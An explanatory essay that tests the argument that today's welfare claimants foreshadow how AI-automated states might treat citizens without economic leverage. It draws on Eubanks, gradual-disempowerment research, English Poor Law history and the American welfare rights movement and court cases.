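# Welfare claimants as a precedent for citizens without economic leverage under automated states

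## The claim that welfare claimants show what is coming

A claimant is a person who receives or applies for money, food or care from the state, such as an unemployment payment, a food allowance or a pension. Claimants have recently become a precedent in an argument about artificial intelligence (AI). A government that depends on its citizens' work and taxes has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. Claimants supply less work and less tax than other adults, and governments often treat them with suspicion. If machines one day do most of the work and bring in most of the revenue, most citizens would be in the same position, and the treatment of claimants today could show them what to expect.

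In steps:

1. States treat people well partly because they need them, as workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
2. Of all their citizens, states need claimants least.
3. States treat claimants worse than other citizens.
4. AI may leave states with as little need for most citizens as they now have for claimants.
5. So most citizens should expect the treatment that claimants get.

Economic leverage is the power a person has over a government because it needs their work, taxes or military service. Political leverage does not depend on that need and comes chiefly from votes, court cases, protest and public sympathy. The argument concerns a hypothetical automated state, whose revenue, administration and policing come largely from machines and so depend little on its citizens' work. Economic leverage would mostly disappear in such a state.

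Claimants may well be both the citizens a state could most easily do without and the citizens it treats worst, but the first fact need not cause the second. Many claimants are also poor, politically quiet and unpopular. If they are treated badly because they are unpopular, a whole population out of work would not necessarily be treated the same way.

### "You're next"

The warning comes from a conversation in about 2004, when Virginia Eubanks, now a political scientist, was doing community technology work with poor adults in Troy, New York. She was talking to a young mother on benefits, whom she calls Dorothy, about the electronic card that had replaced paper food stamps. Dorothy liked the card but said that her caseworker used it to look through her purchases. She said that poor women were the test subjects for surveillance technology and that people like Eubanks should pay attention: "You're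 next." Eubanks told the story in *The American Prospect* (2014), seven months after Edward Snowden began to disclose how the US National Security Agency collected data on ordinary Americans. The wording differs slightly in the version she gave to Adler-Bell (2018), in *The High-Tech Poorhouse*, so it is best to take the phrase as the gist of what Dorothy said.

Eubanks's theory is that governments and companies try out new monitoring technology in "low rights environments", such as poor communities, harsh benefit programmes and war zones, where nobody expects much accountability from officials, and later use it on everyone. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, similarly forecasts that if a country lets its government watch one disfavoured group, everyone will soon be "under the microscope".

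The evidence for this spread is thinner than the phrase suggests. The transfer Eubanks traces most fully is that of a loudspeaker that causes pain at long range. An American contractor developed it for the military after the bombing of the warship USS Cole in 2000, and it was used to disperse protesters in Pittsburgh in 2009. That route did not pass through a benefit office. Maréchal (2015) notes in *First They Came for the Poor* that for decades American claimants have had to document their lives in detail to get small sums, while people who receive public money as tax rebates, who are often richer and get much larger sums, have had to show very little. If close scrutiny naturally spread from the poor to richer people, it should have reached the rebates by now.

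Dorothy's point about test subjects has better support. Blake reports in Newsweek's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have bought AI tools that analyse food-aid cases and flag possible problems. The programme feeds about 36 million Americans. In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that selects claims for review in Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. The department says staff will make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). Four weeks before that report, a minister denied in a written answer that the department uses AI to refer claims "directly" for fraud investigation (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). Both statements can be true, since a review checks whether a claim is accurate and an investigation looks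 for a crime, but a claimant whose payment is at stake may experience them the same way.

### The argument from state dependence

The economic half of the argument came later, from other people. In January 2025 Jan Kulveit and five co-authors described "gradual disempowerment", the loss of human influence over economies, cultures and states as AI replaces people step by step, without any sudden takeover. *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the version they presented at a machine-learning conference, opens by claiming that economies and governments have stayed roughly in line with human interests because they could not run without human participation. Once machines can do the same jobs better or more cheaply, the paper argues, that tie weakens without anyone having to plan it.

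Section 4 of the original paper applies this to states. A government that taxes AI profits instead of wages has little incentive to ensure that wage earners are represented. A ruler who depends on soldiers and officials also has to worry that they will refuse an order, and replacing them with software can remove that worry.

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, reach a similar conclusion by looking at oil states. They argue that states and large companies care about ordinary people both because people make them money, through taxes or profits, and because people can threaten their hold on power, by voting or revolting. Under the present social contract, they write, "the leaders cannot have an economy or a military without the people". Rentier states live mainly on income from a resource such as oil and take little in taxes from their citizens. An oil state gains little from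 building schools, because its income does not depend on whether its citizens can read. Economists call the poor record of many resource-rich countries the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect AI to produce a stronger version, since oil runs out and oil states still need some people to staff the wells, the ministries and the army.

They do not treat this as inevitable. They grant that cultures and institutions have inertia, and that Norway found oil and stayed rich and democratic. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which restates the argument to recommend a tax on AI use, is less careful. It describes most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in "abject poverty". That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where the state supports citizens generously although it hardly needs their work.

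Even sympathetic readers doubt parts of the reasoning. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz does not think the link between taxation and representation matters much. Mitt Romney, the Republican candidate for US president in 2012, complained that 47% of Americans paid no income tax, but those people could still vote. Mowshowitz thinks ordinary people have influence because of what they can do when a government ignores them, including striking, rebelling, voting and simply not being there to do the work. He expects AI to take that away too, so he is no more hopeful. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* offers a more optimistic objection, that people could tax AI income at more than half and hand out the proceeds. The arithmetic is plausible, but it leaves open why those in control of the tax would keep sharing it with people who have nothing to offer in return, and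 whether they would gain a new hold over the people living on the payments.

All of this assumes that AI will displace most workers. Anthropic, which builds AI models, accepts in a policy framework on the subject that some displacement may be intrinsic to the technology and that people may eventually work far less. City Journal's *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"* argues instead that no permanent underclass is coming, and that proposed remedies such as a basic income would create one. The history of claimants can help us judge what would happen to people after AI displaced them, but not how much work AI will take over.

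### What each argument lends the other

Kulveit et al. and Drago and Laine base their arguments on economic history and the record of resource-rich countries, not on welfare claimants. *The Intelligence Curse* mentions benefits for the unemployed only as something a state would lose its reason to fund. Eubanks was not writing about states that can do without their people.

Welfare claimants allow a closer comparison than oil states do. Norway and Equatorial Guinea both have oil, but they differ in so many other ways that it is hard to isolate its effect. A claimant and a salaried neighbour in the same American town share a constitution, courts and a ballot paper. If their government treats them very differently, the constitution cannot be the reason. Drago and Laine think democracy is probably necessary for escaping the intelligence curse. Claimants in rich democracies are the nearest available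 test of whether it would help, because they have the vote but comparatively little economic leverage.

Eubanks also describes a different kind of bad treatment. Dorothy complained of too much attention, whereas the resource curse leads one to expect neglect, such as unbuilt schools and empty clinics.

Dorothy used "next" to mean that a tool would spread from claimants to people whose place in society stayed the same, but in the combined argument it means that those people will fall into the claimants' position. Evidence for either claim is not evidence for the other. The gap Maréchal describes between benefits and tax rebates counts against the spread of tools but fits the idea that a person's position determines their treatment.

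The causes also differ. Eubanks attributes the monitoring of claimants to stereotypes of poor women, especially women of colour, as wasteful and dishonest, and the fingerprinting of immigrants to their lack of political power to resist it. She never blames a lack of economic usefulness. Anyone who quotes "You're next" to support the state-dependence argument is therefore using her observation with a different explanation.

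### Seven kinds of leverage

Economic leverage comes in three forms. People can withhold their work. Eubanks told Adler-Bell that eight thousand New York caseworkers went on strike in the 1960s, partly to win better treatment for claimants. People can also make a ruler bargain for taxes, as the English Parliament did in 1640, when Charles I had to recall it to pay for a war after ruling without it for eleven years. And they can matter as soldiers. Drago and Laine give the example of iron weapons, which were plentiful enough to arm much of the population, so mass infantry displaced small elites in chariots and economic inequality fell.

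The other four forms are political:

- Votes, which the 47% in Romney's complaint kept although they paid no income tax.
- Courts. South Africa's High Court found the automated vetting of a relief grant unconstitutional after a think tank and a campaign group sued, although the government has appealed, as the legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains in Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026).
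- Disruption, meaning collective refusal or disorder that imposes costs on a government. Two political scientists whom Drago and Laine cite, Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, trace generous welfare in most Gulf monarchies to rulers' fear of revolt.
- Sympathy. Maréchal describes how the typical American claimant turned, in the public mind, from a virtuous white widow into a lazy black "welfare queen", and how the willingness to pay for benefits shrank.

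Economic and political leverage overlap more than their definitions suggest. The New York strike helped claimants because the benefit office ran on human labour, and an office that runs on software has no caseworkers to walk out. Disruption is also vulnerable to automation. Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones to make revolt much less of a threat. Court rulings and elections do not depend on labour in quite the same way, though someone still has to carry out the result.

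### How little do states need claimants?

The premise that states need claimants least is roughly right, but states do still need them. Many claimants have jobs. Universal Credit tops up low wages as well as supporting people without work, and American food aid goes to many working families. Nearly all claimants pay taxes on what they buy. A government that stopped all their benefits now would lose workers, shoppers and some revenue.

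Claimants are also useful as workers, which is more awkward for the argument. Low benefits with strict conditions push people to take jobs they would otherwise refuse, which suits employers who want cheap labour. In Maréchal's account, the American reform of 1996 rewarded states for getting as many claimants as possible into work, and started from the idea that nearly all parents should have a job even where the wage would not cover childcare. Harshness of this sort exists because somebody wants the claimants' labour. If machines did the low-paid jobs, claimants would lose what bargaining power they had as workers, but the state would also lose one of its reasons for making life on benefits unpleasant. The simple form of the argument counts only the loss of bargaining power, and it is not obvious which effect would be larger.

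So claimants, as a group, have lost less economic leverage than the people an automated state would govern. Losing all of it might lead to worse treatment than any claimant now receives, or it might end the pressure to work that accounts for some of the worst treatment today.

### Four explanations and four questions

At least four explanations compete for the way states treat claimants, and they give different forecasts for an automated state.

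The state-dependence argument holds only if governments look after people mainly because the state needs them economically, in proportion to what they produce, pay or defend. If this is right, the outlook for most citizens under automation is bad, and no change in public opinion will improve it for long.

The obvious rival explanation is that claimants do badly because they have less political power, since they vote, sue and lobby less than other people. Affluent Americans are far more likely to take part in politics than people of limited means, according to an article in Tech Policy Press on the use of AI to cut off health insurance and home care. Eubanks also gave Adler-Bell a political explanation for the computerised hunt for fraud and ineligibility, which she said began in the early 1970s as a backlash against the legal victories of the welfare rights movement. The share of Americans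 below the poverty line who received some cash aid fell from close to half around 1973 to about 30% a decade later and less than 10% by 2018. She does not suggest in this account that the economy suddenly had less use for these people in 1973. If the political explanation is right, the fate of citizens in an automated state depends on whether their votes and lawsuits still bind the government, and a majority without work might have a good deal more political power than today's claimants.

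Claimants' treatment may also depend on deservingness, the public's judgment of whether a person ought to receive help. Voters tend to be harsher towards people who seem able to work but don't than towards those who plainly can't. The public image of claimants changed from widow to "welfare queen" within a single programme, which is good evidence that image matters, but race was so much a part of the change that the effect of judgments about work is hard to isolate. If deservingness is the main cause, the treatment of people without work in an automated economy will depend heavily on whether the public still blames them when there are few jobs.

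Money is the simplest of the four explanations. A government with little to spend per person will ration it, and rationing requires checking claims. American states have begun to buy AI tools for food aid as a new federal law is about to make most states with payment error rates of 6% or more pay between 5% and 15% of the benefit's cost. The national error rate was 10.62% in the 2025 fiscal year, though Blake notes that this figure includes underpayments and mostly reflects honest mistakes. The British government has promised gross savings of £14.6 billion from fraud, error and debt work by the end of the 2030–31 financial year. It plans to add up to 3,000 counter-fraud staff, although the minister told Parliament that benefit fraud was down to 2.2% from a peak of 3.0%, a fall the minister credits to the controls. These governments check claims because they want to spend less, so an automated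 state rich enough not to worry about the cost might stop checking. This is the most optimistic forecast of the four, but it doesn't cover a government that has the money and prefers to keep it.

The explanations can all be partly true, and for a poor single mother in the United States they point the same way, which is why her case alone cannot decide between them. Groups for whom they diverge are more useful. Pensioners have mostly stopped working but vote in large numbers and enjoy public sympathy. Gulf citizens have money behind them and little say in government. Four questions bring out such differences in any case, whether it is an English pauper in 1830 or a resident of Alaska collecting a share of the state's oil wealth:

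1. What did the state need from these people?
2. What power did they have over it?
3. How did it treat them, in money, in conditions and monitoring, and in legal protection?
4. What changed that treatment?

The answers about change matter most, because the treatment of a group that lacks both jobs and votes at a single point in time fits two explanations equally well. If the group later wins better treatment while the state's need for its labour stays the same, economic need cannot be the whole explanation. If its treatment collapses soon after a machine takes over its work, while its votes and reputation are unchanged, that would be the best evidence for the state-dependence argument.

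## English paupers and farm machines, 1795 to 1918

In the early nineteenth century, farm labourers in southern England lost much of their winter work to the threshing machine and lived on parish relief for part of each year. They had no vote. Their treatment worsened as their work disappeared, as the state-dependence argument predicts, but the loss of work was probably not the cause.

From 1601 English law required every parish, the smallest unit of local government, to support its poor through a local property tax called the poor rate. Claimants were known as "paupers". Until about 1750 most were old people, orphans and widows with young children. But according to George Boyer, an economic historian at Cornell University, the share of claimants in the south and east who were men rose from about a third in 1760 to nearly two-thirds in 1820. Real wages there had fallen, spinning and other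 cottage industries had declined, and farmers had turned increasingly to grain, which needs many workers at harvest and few in winter. Relief spending peaked at 2.7% of GDP in 1818–20.

### Speenhamland and the winter layoff

On 6 May 1795 the magistrates of Berkshire, meeting at Speenhamland, adopted the best-known scale of relief. It guaranteed a household a minimum weekly income, whether or not its head had a job, and the minimum rose with the price of bread and the size of the family. In an example reproduced by The Peel Web, a history site, a couple with two children was guaranteed 7 shillings and 6 pence a week when a large loaf cost 1 shilling, and 10 shillings and 3 pence when it cost 1 shilling and 6 pence. If the father earned 8 shillings a week when bread was at the higher price, the parish added 2 shillings and 3 pence. If his employer then cut his wage to 7 shillings, the parish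 added another shilling and the family's income stayed the same, so employers had an incentive to cut wages.

Parishes mostly used such scales only in years of high food prices. In ordinary years they paid weekly sums to labourers with four or more young children and supported labourers who had no work in winter. In *An Economic History of the English Poor Law, 1750–1850* (1990), Boyer built a model of the farm labour market to explain why these payments lasted so long. He explains the reasoning in plain terms in an essay for Econlib.

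A wheat farmer had to make sure his workers were still in the parish at harvest. He could hire them by the year and pay them through the idle months. He could hire them only when he needed them, at a wage high enough to feed a family all year. Or he could hire by the day, lay men off in winter and let the parish feed them until spring. The winter layoff was often cheapest because other people paid part of the poor rate. If the farmers who hired labour paid 60% of it, for example, every 10 shillings of winter relief cost them 6, and shopkeepers, artisans and small family farmers paid the other 4. Large property holders had up to six votes each in parish elections, so the farmers who gained from this arrangement usually controlled the body that ran it.

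The regional pattern of relief spending fits this explanation. In 1831 relief cost about 18 shillings per inhabitant in Suffolk, where 70% of the land was arable, and 9 shillings in Devon, where less than a quarter was. The historian Steven King, whom Boyer cites, attributes the regional differences to local attitudes towards welfare instead. But the royal commission that condemned the old system in 1834 also complained that farmers could dismiss and rehire labourers "according to their daily or even hourly want of them" and make others pay part of the wages.

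The history so far supports the first step of the state-dependence argument, since employers who needed labourers in August had a reason to see them fed in February. But needing labour did not always give landowners a reason to support the people who lived nearby. According to The Victorian Web, some demolished empty houses to keep down the population on their land and hired men from neighbouring parishes, whom they could lay off without raising their own rates.

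### The threshing machine and Captain Swing

Hand threshing, which means beating grain loose from its husks, supplied up to half of a rural labourer's winter income. Horse-powered threshing machines, which spread faster after 1810, made each worker about five times as productive. In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) give winter unemployment in 1834 as 7.6% where the machines had spread and 5.5% elsewhere. Their summary table puts the average winter rate at 12.8%, so the two figures are probably the rise from summer to winter. Summer unemployment did not differ, as the machines replaced winter threshing but not harvest work.

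In August 1830 labourers in Kent began to riot, and the unrest spread across 45 counties. Rioters burned haystacks and farmhouses and extorted money and food. They attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of the year. Many farmers and landowners got threatening letters signed by a mythical "Captain Swing". The army eventually put the riots down, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

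To find out whether the machines had caused the riots, Caprettini and Voth searched 118,758 newspaper issues for advertisements that mentioned threshing machines, added machines from agricultural surveys, and matched the results to riots in 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 13.6% of parishes without a recorded machine and 26.1% of parishes with one. That comparison proves little by itself, since some other local condition could have encouraged both, and farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble. Caprettini and Voth therefore also compared parishes by soil type. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which was harder to grow on Britain's heavy clay. Parishes with heavy soil therefore had fewer machines for a reason unrelated to how discontented their labourers were, and before 1830 they had about as much unrest as other parishes. In 1830–32 they had markedly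 fewer riots.

By this method, each extra machine led to about 6.5 more riots. That number is hard to take literally when the average parish had 0.3 riots. Most machines never appeared in an advertisement. Rioters attacked threshers in 320 parishes, and only 36 of those had advertised one, so each recorded machine may represent about nine real ones. That would reduce the effect to less than one riot per machine, which is still a lot.

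In the half of parishes nearer to manufacturing towns, the link between machines and riots was only about a third as strong, presumably because labourers who lost their winter work could move to the towns. Caprettini and Voth treat this result as suggestive. If it holds, labourers were partly protected by demand for their work elsewhere, and a fully automated economy would have no such towns for them to move to.

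It is less clear whether the riots stopped the machines. A working-paper version of *Rage Against the Machines* reported that adoption of new technology and patenting slowed for decades in the affected areas, but the published article's conclusions do not include this finding.

### Votes for other people

The riots fell between the general elections of summer 1830 and spring 1831. At most 3% of the English population could vote. In March 1831 a bill to widen the franchise passed the House of Commons by 302 votes to 301. Earl Grey, the prime minister, led the Whigs, who favoured limited reform. He had the King dissolve Parliament so that he could seek a bigger majority. In *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, Aidt and Franck (2015) used the 1831 election to test the theory that elites share power when they fear they may otherwise lose it all.

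Aidt and Franck counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies and examined how the seats changed hands. The average share won by Whigs and their Radical allies rose from 42.9% to 56.6%. After allowing for each constituency's past voting, economy and electoral rules, each extra riot nearby was associated with a rise of 0.47 percentage points. On that estimate, the riots raised the average share from 42.9% to 48.1%. Aidt and Franck call this about half of the increase, but on their own figures it is nearer two-fifths.

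Their bolder claim, that the Whigs would have had no majority without the riots, depends on a second method. The riots spread outwards from Kent, so Aidt and Franck use a constituency's travel time from Sevenoaks, where they place the first riots, to predict how many it saw. Travel time should otherwise be unrelated to how a constituency's voters changed their minds. This method gives an effect about five times as large as the first. Multiplied by the average of 9.5 nearby riots, the effect comes to 24 points, well over the whole swing. Saiegh (2024) reanalysed the study in *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization* and concluded that the gap between the two estimates is a statistical artefact, and that the evidence does not show that the riots were instrumental in passing reform or that fear of revolution moved the voters. Leon-Ablan, Aidt and Satchell (2021)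 also found, in *The Social Dynamics of Collective Action*, that news of the riots travelled through personal and trade networks and not through transport networks, which is in some tension with a method based on travel time by road.

The smaller estimate is safer. A good check supports it, because the riots do not predict the result of the 1830 election, which came before most of them. The riots probably helped the reformers, but whether they were decisive is an open question. As Aidt and Franck acknowledge, the Whig leaders wanted reform before the riots began, and the 1831 election was one of five points at which the bill could have failed.

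The Reform Act of 1832 roughly doubled the electorate, to between 4% and 6% of the population. It gave the vote to men with property worth £10 a year, but not to the farm labourers behind the rural unrest. Aidt and Franck interpret the reform as an attempt by existing voters to satisfy middle-class dissidents who might otherwise have used that unrest to start a revolution.

### Less eligibility and the workhouse

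The government appointed a royal commission in 1832, partly because of the labourers' riots and partly because economists such as Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo had been blaming relief for the poverty it was meant to cure. In the *Poor Law Commissioners' Report of 1834*, Senior and Chadwick criticised people who called the old system intolerable but objected to any remedy that caused immediate inconvenience.

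Senior and Chadwick's own remedy was less eligibility, the rule that life on relief must be worse than the life of the poorest worker. "Eligible" then meant desirable. In the passage that The Peel Web reprints, they argue that wherever paupers live better than independent labourers, the labourers' wages and diligence decline and they have every reason to become paupers themselves. The workhouse put the rule into practice. An official does not have to investigate whether a man could find a job if the only help on offer is a place in an institution that anyone with a job would refuse. Unlike Malthus and Ricardo, Senior and Chadwick did not want to abolish relief, because they thought it wrong to let people starve who could not support themselves.

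Parliament passed the Poor Law Amendment Act within months. According to UK Parliament's *Poor Law reform*, the Act created about 600 elected boards of guardians, each with its own workhouse, and ended relief at home for the able-bodied to compel them to work. Many boards kept paying people at home because workhouses cost more per person, and in 1841 only about 15% of paupers lived in one. The threat of the workhouse still deterred people from seeking relief, and the Act also weakened the farmers who had relied on relief to support their labourers in winter. By Boyer's figures, real relief spending per head fell by 43% between 1831 and 1841. He attributes this mainly to the change in administration, not to a fall in poverty.

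The timing does not fit the state-dependence argument well. Threshing machines spread quickly from about 1810. If labourers had lost relief as a direct result of losing their winter work, relief spending should have fallen over the next twenty years. Instead it fluctuated, and real spending per head was still higher in 1831 than in 1803. It collapsed only after Parliament changed the law. These national figures could hide an earlier decline in the parishes with the most machines, but they give no sign that the state stopped paying relief because it no longer needed people.

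Less eligibility made relief harsh in order to deter claimants, which makes sense only if there is work for them to do instead. Farmers still wanted labourers, and Senior and Chadwick wanted those labourers to be industrious and to cost ratepayers little. The American scholars Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward later developed a general theory that governments expand relief to calm disorder and cut it back to enforce work.

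### Relief at the price of a vote

The Reform Act left labourers out, and in the boroughs it also barred any man who had received parish relief in the previous year. Salmon (2026) notes in *Who could vote?* that even a free vaccination could disqualify a man. Higginbotham explains in *Poor Relief Disfranchisement* that taking relief continued to disqualify voters until 1918, although from 1885 Parliament exempted people who had received only medical care. In a 1900 debate recorded in Hansard, an MP complained that electors were losing their votes because a wife or another relative was in the county asylum, even when they paid the weekly charge. The Attorney General replied that he knew of no authoritative ruling and that the government had no plans to legislate.

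The law denied otherwise qualified men the vote because they were paupers, which makes it hard to separate their economic weakness from their political weakness. About a tenth of the population received relief each year between 1850 and 1870, though many of them were women and children who could not have voted anyway.

In 1867 Parliament gave the vote to many working men in the towns, but this did not help the people it left out. Within a few years, Poor Law guardians across England and Wales began a campaign against relief at home, and the number of paupers who received it fell by a third between 1871 and 1876. Help for working-class families later improved mostly outside the Poor Law, through public work schemes from 1886, pensions for poor people over 70 from 1908 and national insurance from 1911.

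The UK Parliament's *Representation of the People Act* (1918) ended the disqualification. Section 9 provides that nobody shall lose a vote because they, or someone they support, have received poor relief. The next subsection takes the vote away from conscientious objectors until five years after the war, unless they had done war service or other work of national importance. The Act also lets men who had served in the war vote from the age of 19. Parliament was rewarding people whom the state had needed as soldiers, as one would expect from the state-dependence argument. The Act gives no reason for readmitting paupers, who may just have benefited from a franchise that now covered nearly all men.

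The years between the wars fit the argument less well. Unemployment was high for most of them, so the state had little use for many claimants' labour, but claimants could now vote. Between 1921 and 1923 the number of people on relief at home rose by 1,051,000, while the number in workhouses and similar institutions rose by only 21,000. Real spending per head in 1936 was more than twice its 1921 level. Britain was richer than in 1834, and many of the unemployed had fought for it, so the vote need not be the whole explanation. But some of the officials who paid the relief evidently thought the vote mattered. In 1927 the Bradford guardians, with support from Cardiff, asked the government to take the vote away from people on relief again, "in the interests of public probity", according to Hansard (1927). A minister replied that electoral reform was under consideration, but promised nothing.

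## American mothers on cash aid: protest and court victories

Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC) was the main American cash aid programme for poor single mothers from 1935 until a 1996 law replaced it. The mothers who claimed it had little economic leverage, since few could have hurt an employer by walking out and they paid little tax. Yet between about 1960 and 1975 they won easier access to the programme, the right to a hearing before a welfare office could stop their payments, and an end to some of the snooping into their private lives. The number of families on AFDC rose from 1 million in 1965 to 3 million by 1973 (Goodman-Bacon and Cunningham, 2019, *Changes in Family Structure and Welfare Participation Since the 1960s*).

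Demand for the labour of many of these families had, if anything, fallen, as machines were replacing farm workers in the South. *The Changing Face of Welfare*, an article in a student law review, describes how this pushed unskilled labourers into northern cities, where those who found no job had only the local welfare programme to live on.

### A man in the house

The federal and state governments paid for AFDC, but local offices largely decided who got it, and the law gave them little guidance. In *Reforming Welfare*, Handler and Hollingsworth (1970) drew on interviews with 766 Wisconsin families and the officials who dealt with them, and found that AFDC statutes usually left even the standard of need undefined. One caseworker might tell a mother about a special grant while another never mentioned it, and supervisors could not easily find out.

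Many offices used this freedom to judge mothers' morals. According to CLASP (2026), an American anti-poverty organisation, they could refuse aid to a parent they considered unfit until the early 1960s. Places with large Black populations were especially likely to adopt such policies, and officials often treated Black and never-married mothers as unsuitable by definition. Officials could also end a claim at any sign of a man in the household, arguing that the children now had his income to live on or that their mother was behaving immorally.

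Some welfare offices raided claimants' homes to look for a man. In Alameda County, California, caseworkers carried out such searches early on a Sunday morning in 1963. The county fired Benny Parrish, a blind caseworker, for refusing to take part. California's supreme court ruled in his favour in 1967 and held that the searches were unconstitutional.

Goodman-Bacon and Cunningham cite earlier research that attributes the arbitrary decisions of local offices to ideas about who deserved help, to racial discrimination and to local demand for labour. Employers' need for workers therefore counted against mothers, because it gave officials a reason to refuse them aid. A mother could lose her benefit at harvest time because a farmer wanted her labour.

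### Relief and disorder

Frances Fox Piven, a political scientist, and Richard Cloward, a professor of social work, gave the best-known explanation of why poor people sometimes win even without economic leverage. In *Regulating the Poor* (1971), they argued that governments expand relief when economic upheaval leads to disorder, then cut the rolls once calm returns so that people will take whatever jobs they can get. Governments keep some old and disabled people on relief but make it so degrading that everyone else prefers the worst job to no job.

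Piven later explained the labour side of the theory in more detail in *Welfare and Work*. Benefits put a floor under wages, because people who can live on them don't have to accept a job that pays less. When a government cuts benefits, more women compete for the worst-paid work, and wages fall even for women who never claimed anything. Piven cites Elaine McCrate's comparison of American states, in which the wages of young women with at most a high-school education were 3% lower for each $100 less in benefits. That fits the theory, but low wages could also cause low benefits, because a state that follows the rule of less eligibility has to keep benefits low when wages are low.

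Piven and Cloward's theory attributes the growth of relief in the 1960s mostly to disorder. By their count, the number of families on AFDC rose by only 17% in the 1950s, although machines were already displacing many southern farm workers. It rose by 107% between the end of 1960 and early 1969, mostly after 1964, when a series of riots began in Black neighbourhoods of American cities. Many of the families who joined the rolls had been poor and out of work for years before they received relief. Governments acted, they argue, when unrest made it dangerous to keep ignoring these families.

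But the rioters were mostly young men, while AFDC went mostly to mothers and children. The mothers' power therefore came partly from other people's riots, much as English householders got the vote after the Swing riots without having rioted themselves.

Piven and Cloward also had a plan for nonviolent disruption. In "The Weight of the Poor", published in *The Nation* in May 1966, they estimated that for every person on relief at least one more qualified but did not receive it. If all of them applied at once, their claims would overwhelm local welfare offices and exhaust city budgets. City politicians, most of them Democrats, would then have to choose between poor Black voters and white taxpayers, and would plead with the federal government to take over the problem. Piven and Cloward hoped that Congress would respond with a guaranteed minimum income.

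The plan relied on governments having promised more than they expected to pay. This gave even people with no work to withhold a way to impose costs, and nobody had to strike or break the law.

### The National Welfare Rights Organization

George Wiley, a chemist turned civil rights organiser, took up part of the plan. With claimants such as Johnnie Tillmon of Los Angeles, he built the National Welfare Rights Organization (NWRO) from local groups in 1966 and 1967. Most of its members were Black mothers. At its peak around 1969, it had perhaps 25,000 paying members, or fewer than 2% of the families on AFDC.

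The local groups gave out plain-language manuals on the benefit rules, petitioned for additional benefits and organised protests against officials' decisions. Their most effective campaigns were for special grants, which offices could make for things like winter coats and beds but seldom advertised. Crowds of mothers sat in at welfare offices with completed forms and refused to leave until someone dealt with them. A mother who joined could see results within days.

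This success did not last. In 1968 New York City, where the movement was strongest, replaced most special grants with a flat payment, and organisers there lost their best means of attracting members. Piven and Cloward, who had advised Wiley, later argued in *Poor People's Movements* (1977) that building a national membership had been a mistake because it used up energy that could have gone into disruption. Wiley thought that poor people needed an organisation that would outlast the unrest, but neither approach won them a guaranteed income.

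The mothers came closest to winning a guaranteed income with President Nixon's Family Assistance Plan of 1969, which would have guaranteed $1,600 a year to a family of four, with a work test. Only eight states paid less than that, according to Handler and Hollingsworth, so most families already on AFDC stood to gain little. The NWRO demanded $5,500 and campaigned against the plan. The House passed it in 1970, but the Senate never did. The NWRO's opposition seems to have hurt mothers in the lowest-paying states, though conservative senators might have stopped the bill anyway. Wiley left at the end of 1972, and the organisation went bankrupt in 1975.

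### What the courts gave and withheld

Claimants did better in court, with lawyers paid by the federal government. Its Legal Services Program, part of President Johnson's War on Poverty, began in 1965 and opened law offices in poor neighbourhoods. These offices handled 282,000 cases in 1968 and over a million in 1971. Only about 7% of the cases challenged welfare offices, but some of those changed the rules nationwide.

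The first big victory was the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *King v. Smith* (1968). Mrs. Sylvester Smith, a widow with four children, worked early shifts as a cook and waitress for at most $20 a week. Alabama stopped the children's aid because a man visited her at weekends. Under the state's "substitute father" rule, a man who had a sexual relationship with a mother counted as her children's father, even if he gave them nothing. State officials disagreed about how often the couple had to have sex for the rule to apply. The Court recounted that one thought at least once a week, another once every three months and another once every six months. In the two and a half years after the rule took effect, the number of children on AFDC in Alabama fell by about 16,000, or 22%.

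The Court held that Congress had used "parent" to mean someone with a legal duty to support the child, and Smith's visitor had no such duty. Because the Court was interpreting a statute, Congress could in principle have reversed the ruling by changing the law.

In *Shapiro v. Thompson* (1969), the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that states could not refuse AFDC to people who had lived there for less than a year. The states argued that they had to protect their welfare programmes, and Congress had authorised the rule. The Court held that it denied newcomers equal protection and penalised people for using their right to travel.

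The U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) did more than any other decision to change the balance of power between claimants and welfare offices. New York had let claimants contest the end of their benefits at a full hearing, but only after the money had stopped. The Court quoted a lower court's view that cutting off a person in "brutal need" without a prior hearing was unconscionable. It required offices, before ending benefits, to explain their reasons and to let the claimant speak, present evidence and confront opposing witnesses. The hearing did not have to resemble a trial, and the state did not have to provide a lawyer.

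Holding the hearing before the cutoff mattered a great deal, because the office had to keep paying while it made its case. When payments stopped first, every week of delay hurt the claimant and saved the office money. Australian claimants later fought over a similar question of who had to prove what when their government sent them automated debt notices under the Robodebt scheme. American claimants used the hearings, and offices dealt with about 29,300 in the second half of 1970 and more than 86,000 in the first half of 1975, according to Goodman-Bacon and Cunningham.

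Two weeks after *Goldberg*, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against welfare claimants in *Dandridge v. Williams* (1970). Two parents with eight children each had challenged Maryland's limit on AFDC payments, which the Court described as about $250 a month regardless of a family's size or needs. The Court upheld the limit because states needed only a reasonable basis for their welfare spending rules, and judges should not "second guess" how officials divided limited funds. A year later, in *Wyman v. James*, it also allowed New York to stop paying a mother who would not let a caseworker visit her home.

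Claimants had a right to fair procedure but not to any particular amount. CLASP describes a constitutional right to some minimum of support as one of the movement's most ambitious goals, which it never reached. A state needed a hearing to stop one family's benefit, but it could reduce the real value of every family's benefit by not raising payments with inflation. Davey (1995) reports in *The fate of the placid poor* that average monthly payments for a family of three, in 1985 dollars, fell from $520 in 1968 to $325 in 1985.

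The claimants' access to lawyers was not secure either, because it depended on government funding. In the mid-1970s, Congress moved legal aid to a new corporation with tighter restrictions. Goodman-Bacon and Cunningham report that by 1980, suits meant to change the system had almost disappeared.

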